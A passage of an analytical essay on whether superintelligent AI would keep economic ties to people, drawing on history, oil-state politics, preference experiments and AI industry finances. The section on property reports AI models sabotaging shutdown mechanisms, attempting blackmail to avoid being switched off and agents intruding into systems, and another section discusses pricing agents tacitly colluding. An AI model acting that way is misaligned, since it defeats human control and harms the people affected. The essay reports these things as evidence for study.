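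The essay's advice against giving humans and robots different laws or separate systems conflicts with several ways of protecting people. A separate currency for AI agents, like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe, would separate the two groups, and so would land that only humans may own. Salib and Goldstein would put humans and AIs under the same contract law, but they would deny AI systems any general right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities. Each of these measures could make people safer while people are strong enough to enforce it. Once they aren't, AIs could use the same distinction against them.

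Unlike Thompson's taxing AI, shared law would protect people who own property but do no work. It would do less for people who own nothing, because AIs could still legally outbid them.

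## Historical cases: horses, land seizures, mineral enclaves and oil states

Yudkowsky draws two warnings from history, about working horses and Native American land. People who expect AI to stay economically tied to humans cite other examples, such as Norway's oil fund. In all these cases one side was far more productive or far stronger than the other, and the records are good enough to see how the weaker side fared.

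### Horses and tractors

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell 87 per cent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (Csorba, 1959). The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

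Tractors were cheaper to run. In a wartime study in the South cited by Csorba, they cut operating costs per acre by up to half for certain jobs, compared with mules. They also let farmers grow crops to sell on land that had fed their animals. Around 1915, horses and mules ate the crops from roughly 90 million acres, about a quarter of all harvested cropland.

The herd shrank faster over time, by 44 per cent in the twenty years to 1940, 46 per cent in the next ten and 57 per cent in the eight after that. In 1940, the number slaughtered to make animal food equalled only 6 per cent of the herd's decline, so most farmers had probably just stopped breeding replacements. By 1956 it equalled 49 per cent. Work animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms, which had too few acres for a tractor to pay for itself.

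The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that dividing a constant harvest by a falling number of horses makes horses look more productive. If 100 horses help bring in 1,000 tonnes and farmers then replace 90 of them, output per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 100, even as horses become less worth keeping. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that employers still need workers. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their leading role in production as horses had. His reason, according to Conversable Economist (2016), was that computers were taking over the work of the human nervous system as well as of muscle.

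He was at best early, since American employment grew from about 100 million in 1983 to more than 160 million in 2025. But demand for horses also grew for decades during the age of steam. The census counted 10.4 million horses on American farms in 1880 and 19.8 million in 1910. Railways had increased the need for them by bringing more goods to the stations that horses served. That growth didn't protect horses once a machine could do the remaining work.

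Horses owned nothing and bought nothing, and their owners decided whether they had foals. Leontief said that human beings are not horses, since they can reason and vote, and he wanted voters to choose a shorter working week and income support. The case is therefore much weaker evidence about people who own property and can change the law than it is about wages. It is good evidence about wages because millions of farmers with no hostility to horses removed most of them within forty years, simply by comparing costs. Horses have since made a partial recovery, from about 4.5 million in 1959 to 6.65 million today, mostly because people enjoy riding them. That recovery depended on their owners' preferences, which the horses didn't control, and a similar recovery for people would require an AI to be fond of them.

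### Deerskins and cotton land

The Choctaws, who lived mainly in what is now Mississippi, traded deerskins with Europeans for about a century from 1700. In return they received guns, powder, cloth, kettles and, later, a great deal of rum. The regional trade was large. South Carolina alone shipped an average of about 54,000 deerskins a year to England between 1699 and 1715, according to the historian Verner Crane.

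For about the first sixty years, the Choctaws could play French traders off against British ones, much as people in Thompson's second case can move their zinc to a rival AI. France lost its territory east of the Mississippi in 1763. Deer became scarcer, and hunters went into debt to the trading companies. In 1803 President Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts, because they would then be willing to give up land to pay them off.

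Two years later, in the Treaty of Mount Dexter, the Choctaws ceded about 4.1 million acres. The United States paid $50,500, including $48,000 for debts to traders, and promised another $3,000 a year. The initial payment came to just over 1 cent an acre, while the government sold public land for at least $2 an acre.

The cotton gin, patented in 1794, had made it profitable to grow short-staple cotton inland, so a planter could earn far more from an acre of Choctaw land than a hunter could. Over the next few decades many Choctaws took up farming and cattle, and Choctaw warriors fought on the American side in the war of 1813–14 against part of the Creek nation. Even so, in 1830 they signed away their last 11 million or so acres in Mississippi under heavy pressure from the federal government. Most of them moved to what is now Oklahoma over the next three years, and many died on the way. Mississippi's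 population rose from 137,000 in 1830 to 376,000 in 1840.

A similar trade lasted much longer where settlers couldn't farm. The Hudson's Bay Company began buying furs from Cree hunters in 1670, and two centuries later the Cree still lived on most of the land around the bay. On the prairies to the south, where wheat would grow, Canada obtained the land by treaty between 1871 and 1877, within a few years of taking over the company's territory. The fur trade was profitable in both places, so the land's value for farming explains the difference better than the trade's value does.

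This supports Yudkowsky's main point that voluntary trade can benefit both sides for a hundred years and still give the stronger one no lasting reason to leave the weaker one its land. The Choctaws also lost part of that land through debts and signed contracts, which is close to what Korinek and Stiglitz fear when they suggest limiting people's right to sell to AIs. The comparison is weakest on geography, because settlers wanted the fertile, well-watered soil where people already lived, while an AI sector might prefer deserts or orbit. However, settlers also started on a strip of coast and moved inland as their numbers grew, and an AI sector could expand in a similar way.

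### Chiefs who kept their land

In 1895 Cecil Rhodes wanted the British government to hand the Bechuanaland Protectorate, now Botswana, to his British South Africa Company. Three Tswana rulers, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, travelled to Britain and campaigned against him, with help from churches and the temperance movement. The government agreed to keep their territories under its own protection in return for a strip of land for a railway. A few weeks later, Rhodes's associates launched a failed raid on the Transvaal, which ruined his chances of getting the rest of the protectorate.

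Botswana was among the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. Prospectors found diamonds the next year, and the government used its control of the mineral rights to negotiate with De Beers for a half share in the mines. It receives roughly four fifths of the profits through taxes, royalties and dividends. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana and Norway as resource-rich economies that have done better than most.

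The rulers won because a power stronger than Rhodes was willing to restrain him, and its voters cared what happened. They were also lucky that much of the country was semi-desert and that nobody had found the diamonds yet. With ASI, people would need a comparable protector, such as a government that still controlled AI systems stronger than the one threatening them. The rulers' success didn't protect everyone. Botswana's government later moved San hunter-gatherers out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, and a court ruled in 2006 that the government had acted unlawfully.

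### Lewis's dual economy and the mining enclave

Arthur Lewis, an economist from Saint Lucia, explained in 1954 how a very productive sector can grow beside a poor one for decades without raising wages. Suppose a family of five grows 500 sacks of grain and shares them equally, so each person gets 100. If there are many such families, a mine can attract enough workers by paying somewhat more, say 130. If better machinery then raises the value of a miner's output from 200 sacks to 400, the wage stays at 130 and the mine's profit per worker rises from 70 to 270. Wages rise only when mines and factories have hired so many people that farms run short of workers.

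Lewis expected that to happen eventually, because owners would reinvest their profits and hire more workers. He also noticed that employers can gain from impoverishing the people they need as workers, because what those people could earn on farms sets the wage. He wrote that colonial powers in Africa had taken land, demanded forced labour and imposed taxes that drove people into paid work.

An ASI sector with its own robots would not need to recruit workers from the farms. It would have no reason to keep farmers poor so that they would work for it, but it would also never create the labour shortage that eventually raised wages in Lewis's model. The closer parallel is a mineral enclave, a mine or oil field that uses foreign equipment, hires few local people and exports almost everything. Leontief described a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and ran with fewer than fifty men per shift,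 or more than $3 million of plant per worker if it ran three shifts a day.

An enclave's money reaches the surrounding economy through wages, local purchases and taxes. A hypothetical mine with sales of $1 billion a year might pay 500 local workers $20,000 each, or $10 million in total, buy $40 million of food, transport and repairs nearby, and pay $250 million in taxes and royalties. The other $700 million goes to imported machinery, foreign staff and profits sent abroad. If local people spend 40 cents of each dollar they receive on one another's goods, the $50 million in wages and purchases raises local incomes by about $83 million in total, still much less than the government's $250 million. If the mine then replaced all 500 workers with machines, its direct payments to the country would fall only from $300 million to $290 million.

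Mineral enclaves can produce a large share of a country's exports while employing few of its workers. The International Council on Mining and Metals, an industry association, estimates that in poorer countries with large mining sectors, mining typically accounts for 30 to 60 per cent of exports but only 1 or 2 per cent of jobs. In Chile around 1900, nitrate and iodine made up 14 per cent of GDP and half of government revenue.

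Taxes can therefore tie a nearly workerless sector to the rest of a country, but whether people benefit depends on what the government does with the money. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, yet an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Mining companies pay tax partly because they can't move the deposit to another country, and AI hardware is easier to move.

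### Oil revenue and democracy

Political scientists have studied governments that live on resource income rather than on their people's work, and they call the harm such wealth can do to a country the resource curse. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy observed in 1970 that governments living on oil money from abroad don't have to tax their citizens, and so become independent of them. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the theory to his essay.

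Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds strong evidence that oil keeps authoritarian governments in power longer. From 1960 to 1979, authoritarian countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. In the 1970s, many governments nationalised their oil industries and began collecting profits that had gone to foreign companies. The timing suggests that oil becomes politically harmful when rulers receive the income.

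Some of the best evidence on the mechanism comes from within countries. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which a treatment based on taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, while one based on a windfall didn't. In Brazil, a 10 per cent rise in windfall-like transfers to a municipality was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption federal auditors found. Brazilian towns with more oil money also reported spending more on public services, but much of the money went missing.

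If oil income weakens democracy, countries that lose it should become more democratic. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries where oil production per person had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. It compares each country's score on a democracy index with the general trend among oil producers. The index runs from 0 to 1, converted here to points out of 100.

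| Countries | Change in democracy score 15 years after the peak |
|---|---|
| All 36 | +9 points |
| Peak before 1980 | +8 (not statistically significant) |
| Peak after 1980 | +13 |
| Peak after 1980, less oil per person | +14 |
| Peak after 1980, more oil per person | +20 |

The average score in the sample was 37, so a gain of 13 is substantial. Government revenue had fallen by about 10 percentage points of GDP ten years after the peak, and protests for democracy became more common. But the last row has only six countries, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about causation, since something else might have happened around the time of each peak.

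The main dispute is whether oil causes autocracy at all. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it sold any oil, so comparing it with Denmark is weak evidence that oil causes autocracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) therefore compared countries with their own past, and found no sign that dependence on oil and minerals undermined democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) also found no robust long-run effect.

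Ross replies that year-to-year changes are the wrong test, because a ruler needs many years of high revenue to build a system for buying support. He adds that Haber and Menaldo's published results, which cover 1800 to 2006, reverse once the model treats the period after 1980 separately. Reverse causation is also unlikely to create the false appearance of an oil curse, since oil companies avoid badly governed countries. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do.

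Smith and Waldner think the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They find no evidence for it after correcting for survivorship bias, which presumably arises because small monarchies without oil were less likely to survive as separate states. Ahmadov's 2013 meta-analysis, *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, finds a negative association between oil and democracy overall, but one that varies considerably between regions. The evidence seems good enough to say that oil income has helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships.

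Public services vary even more. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think rulers pay for welfare when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion. On this account, his subjects got hospitals because they could threaten him, and their value as workers mattered little.

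### Norway and Alaska

Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. The country's budget rule lets the government spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, roughly $9,000 per person, on public services. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press when it found oil, so the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns that other countries may struggle to copy its approach.

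Norway is also a less demanding test than it looks, because oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue and the government still depends heavily on taxes from workers. No one knows how its institutions would fare if oil provided 95 per cent.

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, and since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment to about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. The first dividend and the 2025 dividend were both $1,000, but by 2025 that amount bought less than a third as much.

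Both funds show that a public claim on a capital-intensive industry can last for decades, which is encouraging for proposals to give everyone a stake in AI. But neither provides enough to live on, and both operate under courts and elections that don't depend on the oil industry's permission.

### "The intelligence curse"

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the oil argument to AI. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce income for them and can affect whether they stay in power. A state that taxes wages gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive. If AI does the work, the state can live on taxes from AI companies and loses that reason to provide them. Parents may still want human teachers, but nobody in power would have an economic incentive to fund the schools.

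Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, compared with about 75 per cent from oil in Saudi Arabia. If AI pushed the corporate share towards Saudi levels, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

They expect the AI version to be stronger than the oil version. AI could replace the soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which gives rulers a reason to invest in other industries and the people who work in them. Even the threat of revolt, which may have helped the Omanis, would weaken if a government had cheap autonomous drones and could watch everyone.

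If Smith and Waldner are right that oil money did little political damage outside one region, AI money might do less than Drago and Laine fear. Drago and Laine accept that incentives alone don't settle the outcome, because institutions and culture also have a lot of inertia. In their scenario, people are in charge, at least at first, and those people may have relatives and consciences and may risk losing elections. An ASI that controlled its own income would have none of these constraints by default, so the comparison with oil states could be too optimistic.

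However, the studies of oil can't test the part of the argument that matters most for ASI, because every government in them, even the most brutal, relied on human soldiers and officials. Some countries became more democratic as their oil income fell after a peak, but income from AI might never peak. If it doesn't, people would need to secure their claims on AI income while governments still depended on people, as Norway built its institutions before it found oil.

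## Experiments: demand for human work and the conduct of AI agents in markets

People might keep one another in work by paying for a human teacher or musician even when a machine is just as good. Similarly, horse numbers in America have partly recovered because people enjoy riding, long after farmers stopped needing the animals. The growth models allow for jobs that depend on a preference for human work, but can't be used to predict how many there would be. Experiments can help by measuring how much extra people will pay for a human.

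### Imas's relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses "relational sector" for work whose value depends partly on the person who does it, such as nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and live performance. One of his examples is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more machines and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

Imas starts his argument with farming. The share of American workers who farm fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent now because people who grew richer wanted other things more than extra food. He cites the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. If AI makes most goods very cheap, people will in effect be richer, and Imas expects them to spend more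 of their income on human attention. He claims only that labour's share of income won't fall to zero, not that it will rise or stay level.

Rich households already spend roughly this way. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

A commenter on the essay, apparently Trammell, objects that this comparison can't predict what people will buy once AI has invented new things to sell them. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet almost none of their spending goes to performers, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy. Fortune (2026) presents the concert business as evidence of the opposite trend, since a record 159 million people went to Live Nation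 shows in 2025 and the company's revenue passed $25 billion. But even that worldwide revenue is less than a thousandth of American GDP.

Imas replies to a similar point about craftsmen. He argues that factory goods displaced them while most households were still too poor to pay extra for handmade things, and that spending could return to human work once basic goods are cheap enough. He adds that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But that number is a poor measure of how much people prefer human work, because customers often can't choose a machine instead. A family that hires a carer today may want a person, or may only need help lifting their father out of bed.

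### Paying more when others can't buy

Imas thinks demand for human work would be hard to satisfy because people want things that others want but can't have. The evidence comes from four experiments in Imas and Madarász's *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023).

In one of them, 118 people from a university pool could bid for a T-shirt that no shop sold. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die to bar a few people from bidding. There were enough shirts for everyone, so the remaining bidders faced no more competition than before. Yet their median bid was $5, compared with $2.50 when everyone could bid.

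Another experiment offered 100 people online a print of a painting by one of the researchers. The median bid rose by half, from $4 if everyone could buy the print to $6 if a random 40 per cent could not. Imas's essay describes the increase as nearly a doubling, which is true only of the 53 per cent who bid more when others were excluded, whose bids rose from $5 to $9. Another 22 per cent bid less.

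In a third experiment, with 446 people, the researchers varied how many of three other participants might lose the chance to buy. When bidders knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average bid rose from $3.67 when one person might miss out to $4.35 when all three might. When the others wanted it less, bids didn't rise. This makes it unlikely that bidders simply took scarcity as a sign of quality.

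The experiments are good evidence that people will pay more for something when others are excluded from buying it, but none of them compares human work with a machine's. They also suggest a problem for employment, because if customers pay for exclusivity, businesses may profit by selling less and would then need fewer workers. In the print experiment, a seller whose costs were at least $2 a copy would have earned more by turning away 40 per cent of customers.

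### The 44 and 21 per cent figures

In a later study by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed and in whether there was one copy or many. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made art and 21 per cent to the value of AI-made art. He concludes that people see anything an AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies the seller promises.

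These figures compare the price of a single copy with the price of one of many copies of the same kind of art, so they don't measure how much more people pay for human art. Suppose a human-made print is worth $10 as one of many and $14.40 as the only copy. If an AI-made print is also worth $10 as one of many, it is worth $12.10 as the only copy, $2.30 less than the human-made one. But if bidders preferred the AI's picture and would pay $12 for it as one of many, the only copy would be worth $14.52, slightly more than the human-made one. The essay reports neither the bids nor the number of bidders, so readers can't tell from the percentages which kind of art sold for more.

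AI-made art also gained value from being exclusive, but less than human-made art did. A portrait of Alan Turing by the robot Ai-Da sold at auction for $1.08 million in November 2024, according to Columbia Business School. Novelty probably explains much of that price, but the buyer clearly didn't need the portrait to have been painted by a human.

### What people say and what they pay

People express a strong preference for human work when it costs them nothing. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which a total of 27,491 participants consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews similar results for paintings, music and news headlines.

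The preference for human work looks weaker when people have to give something up. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, showed 654 people part of a short story and asked how much money or work they would give to read the rest. Those who believed an AI had written the story thought less of it, but offered just as much and spent as long reading. This was true even of the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more.

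*Creative destruction* (2026) reports an experimental market in which consumers preferred games designed by an AI to games designed by people. They would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed which, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The small difference between these two amounts could easily be due to chance.

These results may be consistent with the ones on art prints. Anyone can copy a story or a computer game, so the buyer doesn't get something unique even if a human made it. The premium for human work may therefore be limited mainly to unique objects and live services. But the evidence on services is thin, because nearly all these experiments used pictures, stories, music or games. A patient choosing between a human nurse and a robot might care much more about the difference than the participants in these experiments did.

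A premium also requires buyers to know who did the work. ProMarket (2026) describes research in which listeners enjoyed AI-generated music, and even preferred it, until they learned where it came from. Sellers of AI music therefore have a good reason not to disclose its origin. Audiences can see that a live performer is human, but a novelist would need enforced labelling rules to prove that a person wrote the book.

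*Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a stricter experiment planned in Britain. The researchers first select pictures and haiku whose makers people can't guess, and match the human and AI works by how much people say they would pay. Bidders then learn whether a person or an AI made each work, and bid in auctions with £12 of real money. A difference in bids would be hard to attribute to quality.

### Where the money comes from

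The demand for human work comes from people, so even a strong preference for it mostly moves money from one person to another. Suppose everyone receives $10,000 a year in dividends or benefits from the AI economy, and that they spend part of their total income on one another's services and the rest on machine-made goods, including food and energy.

| Part of income spent on human services | Total income per person | Wages from those services | Spending on machine-made goods |
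|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12,500 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 80% | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

A stronger taste for human work creates more jobs and higher recorded incomes, and people may enjoy the services a great deal. But they can't buy any more food or energy from the AI sector, because their spending there can't exceed the money that comes in from outside. If the dividends stop, every dollar figure in the table falls to zero.

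The relational sector can still spread money between people. If a tenth of the population owned all the shares, everyone else could earn a living as the owners' teachers, cooks and nurses. This matters for inequality between people, but it gives an AI no reason to keep the owners rich. Imas also hopes such spending would prevent the collapse in demand he modelled earlier, but that too requires somebody to have money to spend.

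The tie would be much stronger if AI systems had their own money and wanted human work for its own sake. Their spending would add to the last column of the table, as exports pay for a country's imports. AI systems learn from human writing, so they might pick up this preference from it. However, none of the experiments above gave an AI its own money to spend on human work. Hadfield and Koh cite studies in which language models choose as if they had consistent preferences, and other work that questions whether those preferences are stable. Even if today's models valued human work, a developer could train that preference out of their successors, deliberately or by accident.

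### AI agents that bargain

AI agents already bargain and set prices in experiments, usually on behalf of people. Some of the language models that Hadfield and Koh discuss bargain much as the economist Ariel Rubinstein's theory predicts. In that theory, two sides take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that is worth less to them with each round of delay, and the more patient side gets more.

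Suppose a person and an AI take turns proposing how to divide $100. The person has rent to pay, so a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents to her now, compared with 99 cents to the AI. If the AI makes the first offer, it gets about $92. If she goes first, she still gets only about $9. Neither side steals or lies, and she is better off than with no deal.

She could send an agent that bargains as if it were in no hurry. If the other side believed it, they would split the money almost equally. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than those of a human lawyer or broker. But both sides can do this, and two very stubborn agents may fail to agree and lose the money they could have split. Delay would also hurt her more than the AI, because she still has rent to pay.

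Agents also differ in skill. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that found "large disparities" in how good a deal different AI agents could get. A person whose agent is weaker than the seller's would lose a little on every purchase. If AI owners always had the better agents, people's share of capital would shrink, just as it would if their investments earned a lower return.

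Agents can also help buyers, because they search more easily than people do, which makes it harder for a shop to overcharge. Dai and Koh, whose model the chapter also describes, find that even agents that choose imperfectly can leave consumers better off, because their choices can push prices down. Agents may be less useful for finding the kind of human services Imas has in mind. In a model by Liang, AI "clones" search among an unlimited number of potential partners on people's behalf. When enough different qualities matter, small errors in how the clones represent people make the search worse than meeting just two candidates in person.

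### Agents that cooperate with one another

Pricing agents can also learn to keep prices high without an agreement. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 500 litres a day at a profit of 50 cents a litre, so each makes $250. A station that lowers its margin to 40 cents sells all 1,000 litres and makes $400 a day, until its rival matches the cut and both make $200. An agent that has learned to expect rivals to match cuts will not cut its price. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent AI agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same effect after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017.

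One explanation is that the agents give up on price cuts too soon. If a cut happens to do badly a few times, an agent may stop trying it and never learn that it is usually profitable. Researchers have lowered prices in simulations by forcing agents to keep experimenting. That remedy requires a regulator who can inspect and change the agents.

AI agents may also be able to cooperate in ways that people can't. In work that Hadfield and Koh describe, each agent can read the other's program before deciding what to do. An agent can then cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return, so two agents can trust each other even if they will never meet again. People have no program to show, so they can't offer the same assurance. That makes it easier to imagine AIs keeping the law among themselves while leaving people out, although the result on cooperation is mainly theoretical so far.

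### Respect for other people's property

In all these bargaining and pricing experiments, property is secure because the agents can haggle over a price but can't take the goods. In separate safety tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to switch it off, and Anthropic's Claude sometimes tried to blackmail people who appeared to be about to shut it down. In 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation.

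The behaviour of these systems shows that an AI can learn from a vast amount of human writing about ownership and still ignore who owns what. It doesn't show what an ASI would want, because none of the systems was a superintelligence or owned anything, and people could still switch them off. Better training might also produce an ASI that respects property more reliably.

Good behaviour by today's agents would be weaker evidence than bad behaviour. An agent that people can still shut down might follow the rules because it respects them, or because it expects to be stopped if it breaks them. Only the first reason could apply to an ASI that people couldn't stop.

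## Observation: what AI companies still need from workers, suppliers and customers

People can shut down today's AI systems by stopping work. If everyone stayed at home, power stations would run short of fuel and repairs, and most data centres would probably stop within weeks.

### One data centre, from the mine to the repair crew

Building a data centre starts with mining minerals such as quartz and copper. Some large mines already use driverless lorries, but people still plan the blasting and repair the machinery. Refiners then turn quartz into silicon pure enough for chips.

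Making chips still takes many workers, even though robots on overhead rails carry the silicon wafers and people rarely touch them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits, had more than 44,000. Each of those machines has over 100,000 parts, and ASML's engineers assemble and adjust it at the customer's factory. Much of this skill is hard to write down. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory because too few local workers knew how to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

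Building a data centre takes thousands of workers. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had more than 6,000 in autumn 2025. Electricians are especially hard to replace with machines because they run cables through half-finished buildings that rarely match the drawings. The United States had about 819,000 electricians in 2024, most of whom never work on a data centre.

A data centre needs far fewer people once it is built. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to step in substantially only three times. But people still have to replace burnt-out chips, and others have to keep the site supplied with electricity and cooling water.

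The workforce is small relative to sales. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had about 36,000 employees in January 2025 and had sold $130.5 billion of products over the previous year, or about $3.6 million per employee. Like the cooling-pump seals in the earlier example, these workers can be indispensable even if they cost AI producers little.

### Shortages of memory and power

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. In December 2025 Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of the demand from several important customers, and it did not expect its new Idaho factory to produce anything before mid-2027. That month it also announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, to leave more for AI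 customers.

Power is the other main shortage. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Transformers, gas turbines and grid connections can each take years to obtain. Better AI could speed up the planning and paperwork, but people still have to cast the turbine blades and install the transformers.

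AI companies order computing capacity years ahead. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google-designed chips that will arrive between 2028 and 2031, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

### Who pays for AI

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion from July to September 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
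| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Part of revenue from firms | roughly 80% (older estimate) | 50% |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (October) | about $50 billion (November) |

Anthropic's revenue and loss figures come from its filings for a stock-market listing, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) summarise. The 80 per cent is an analyst's figure that predates the filing and appears in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

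OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures are less certain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the revenue figure to an unnamed person, but the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, then confirmed it on the record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026). The loss figure comes from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, which Jin describes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The November figure also comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Gupta relays in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

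The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, and OpenAI leaves them out. An unnamed source told Reuters that this difference explains why an earlier estimate of OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion.

These sales are small compared with the industry's capital spending. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, more than five times the latest annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also build for search, shopping and ordinary cloud customers, and a data centre earns money for several years. Still, the gap means that much of the money for AI comes from lenders, investors and older businesses. Meta and Alphabet, for example, earn most of their revenue from advertising,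 which is worth buying only if people have money to spend.

### How much of the demand comes from people

If Morningstar's estimate still holds, individuals paid about $8.4 billion of the $27 billion directly, or a little under a third. Their share is shrinking at OpenAI. Friar said sales to firms doubled in one quarter while sales to consumers grew by 20 per cent, which implies that firms' share of sales rose from about 37 per cent to 50 per cent in that quarter. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, only 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

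An AI company that sells to other firms still depends on people if those firms do. A bank that uses Claude to answer customers' questions would use it less if the customers left. Household consumption makes up about two thirds of American GDP, so most business purchases of AI probably serve a human buyer in the end, though nobody has published the exact proportion. Anthropic's five largest customers, which it doesn't name, provide about a quarter of its revenue. If one of them designs chips for data centres, part of that revenue comes from the AI industry itself.

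OpenAI's advertising business depends on human spending even more directly. Friar said it reached an annualised rate of $3 billion on Cyber Monday, a big day for online shopping, up from $2 billion less than a month earlier. She warned against reading too much into a single day.

Revenue also leaves out the AI that these companies use themselves. When Claude writes code for the next version of Claude, no customer pays for it, although it uses chips and electricity. People's share of AI sales is therefore larger than their share of the work AI systems do.

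### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $15 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, and will receive at least $114.5 billion by 2033. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the same total for Amazon's investment, but counts only $13 billion as already invested and $20 billion as still to come.

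More suppliers bought shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026. The Tech Portal reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion in shares, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* adds the memory maker Micron. These shares carry no votes. Some suppliers also help Anthropic borrow. In one type of deal, a specially created company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another for $63 billion.

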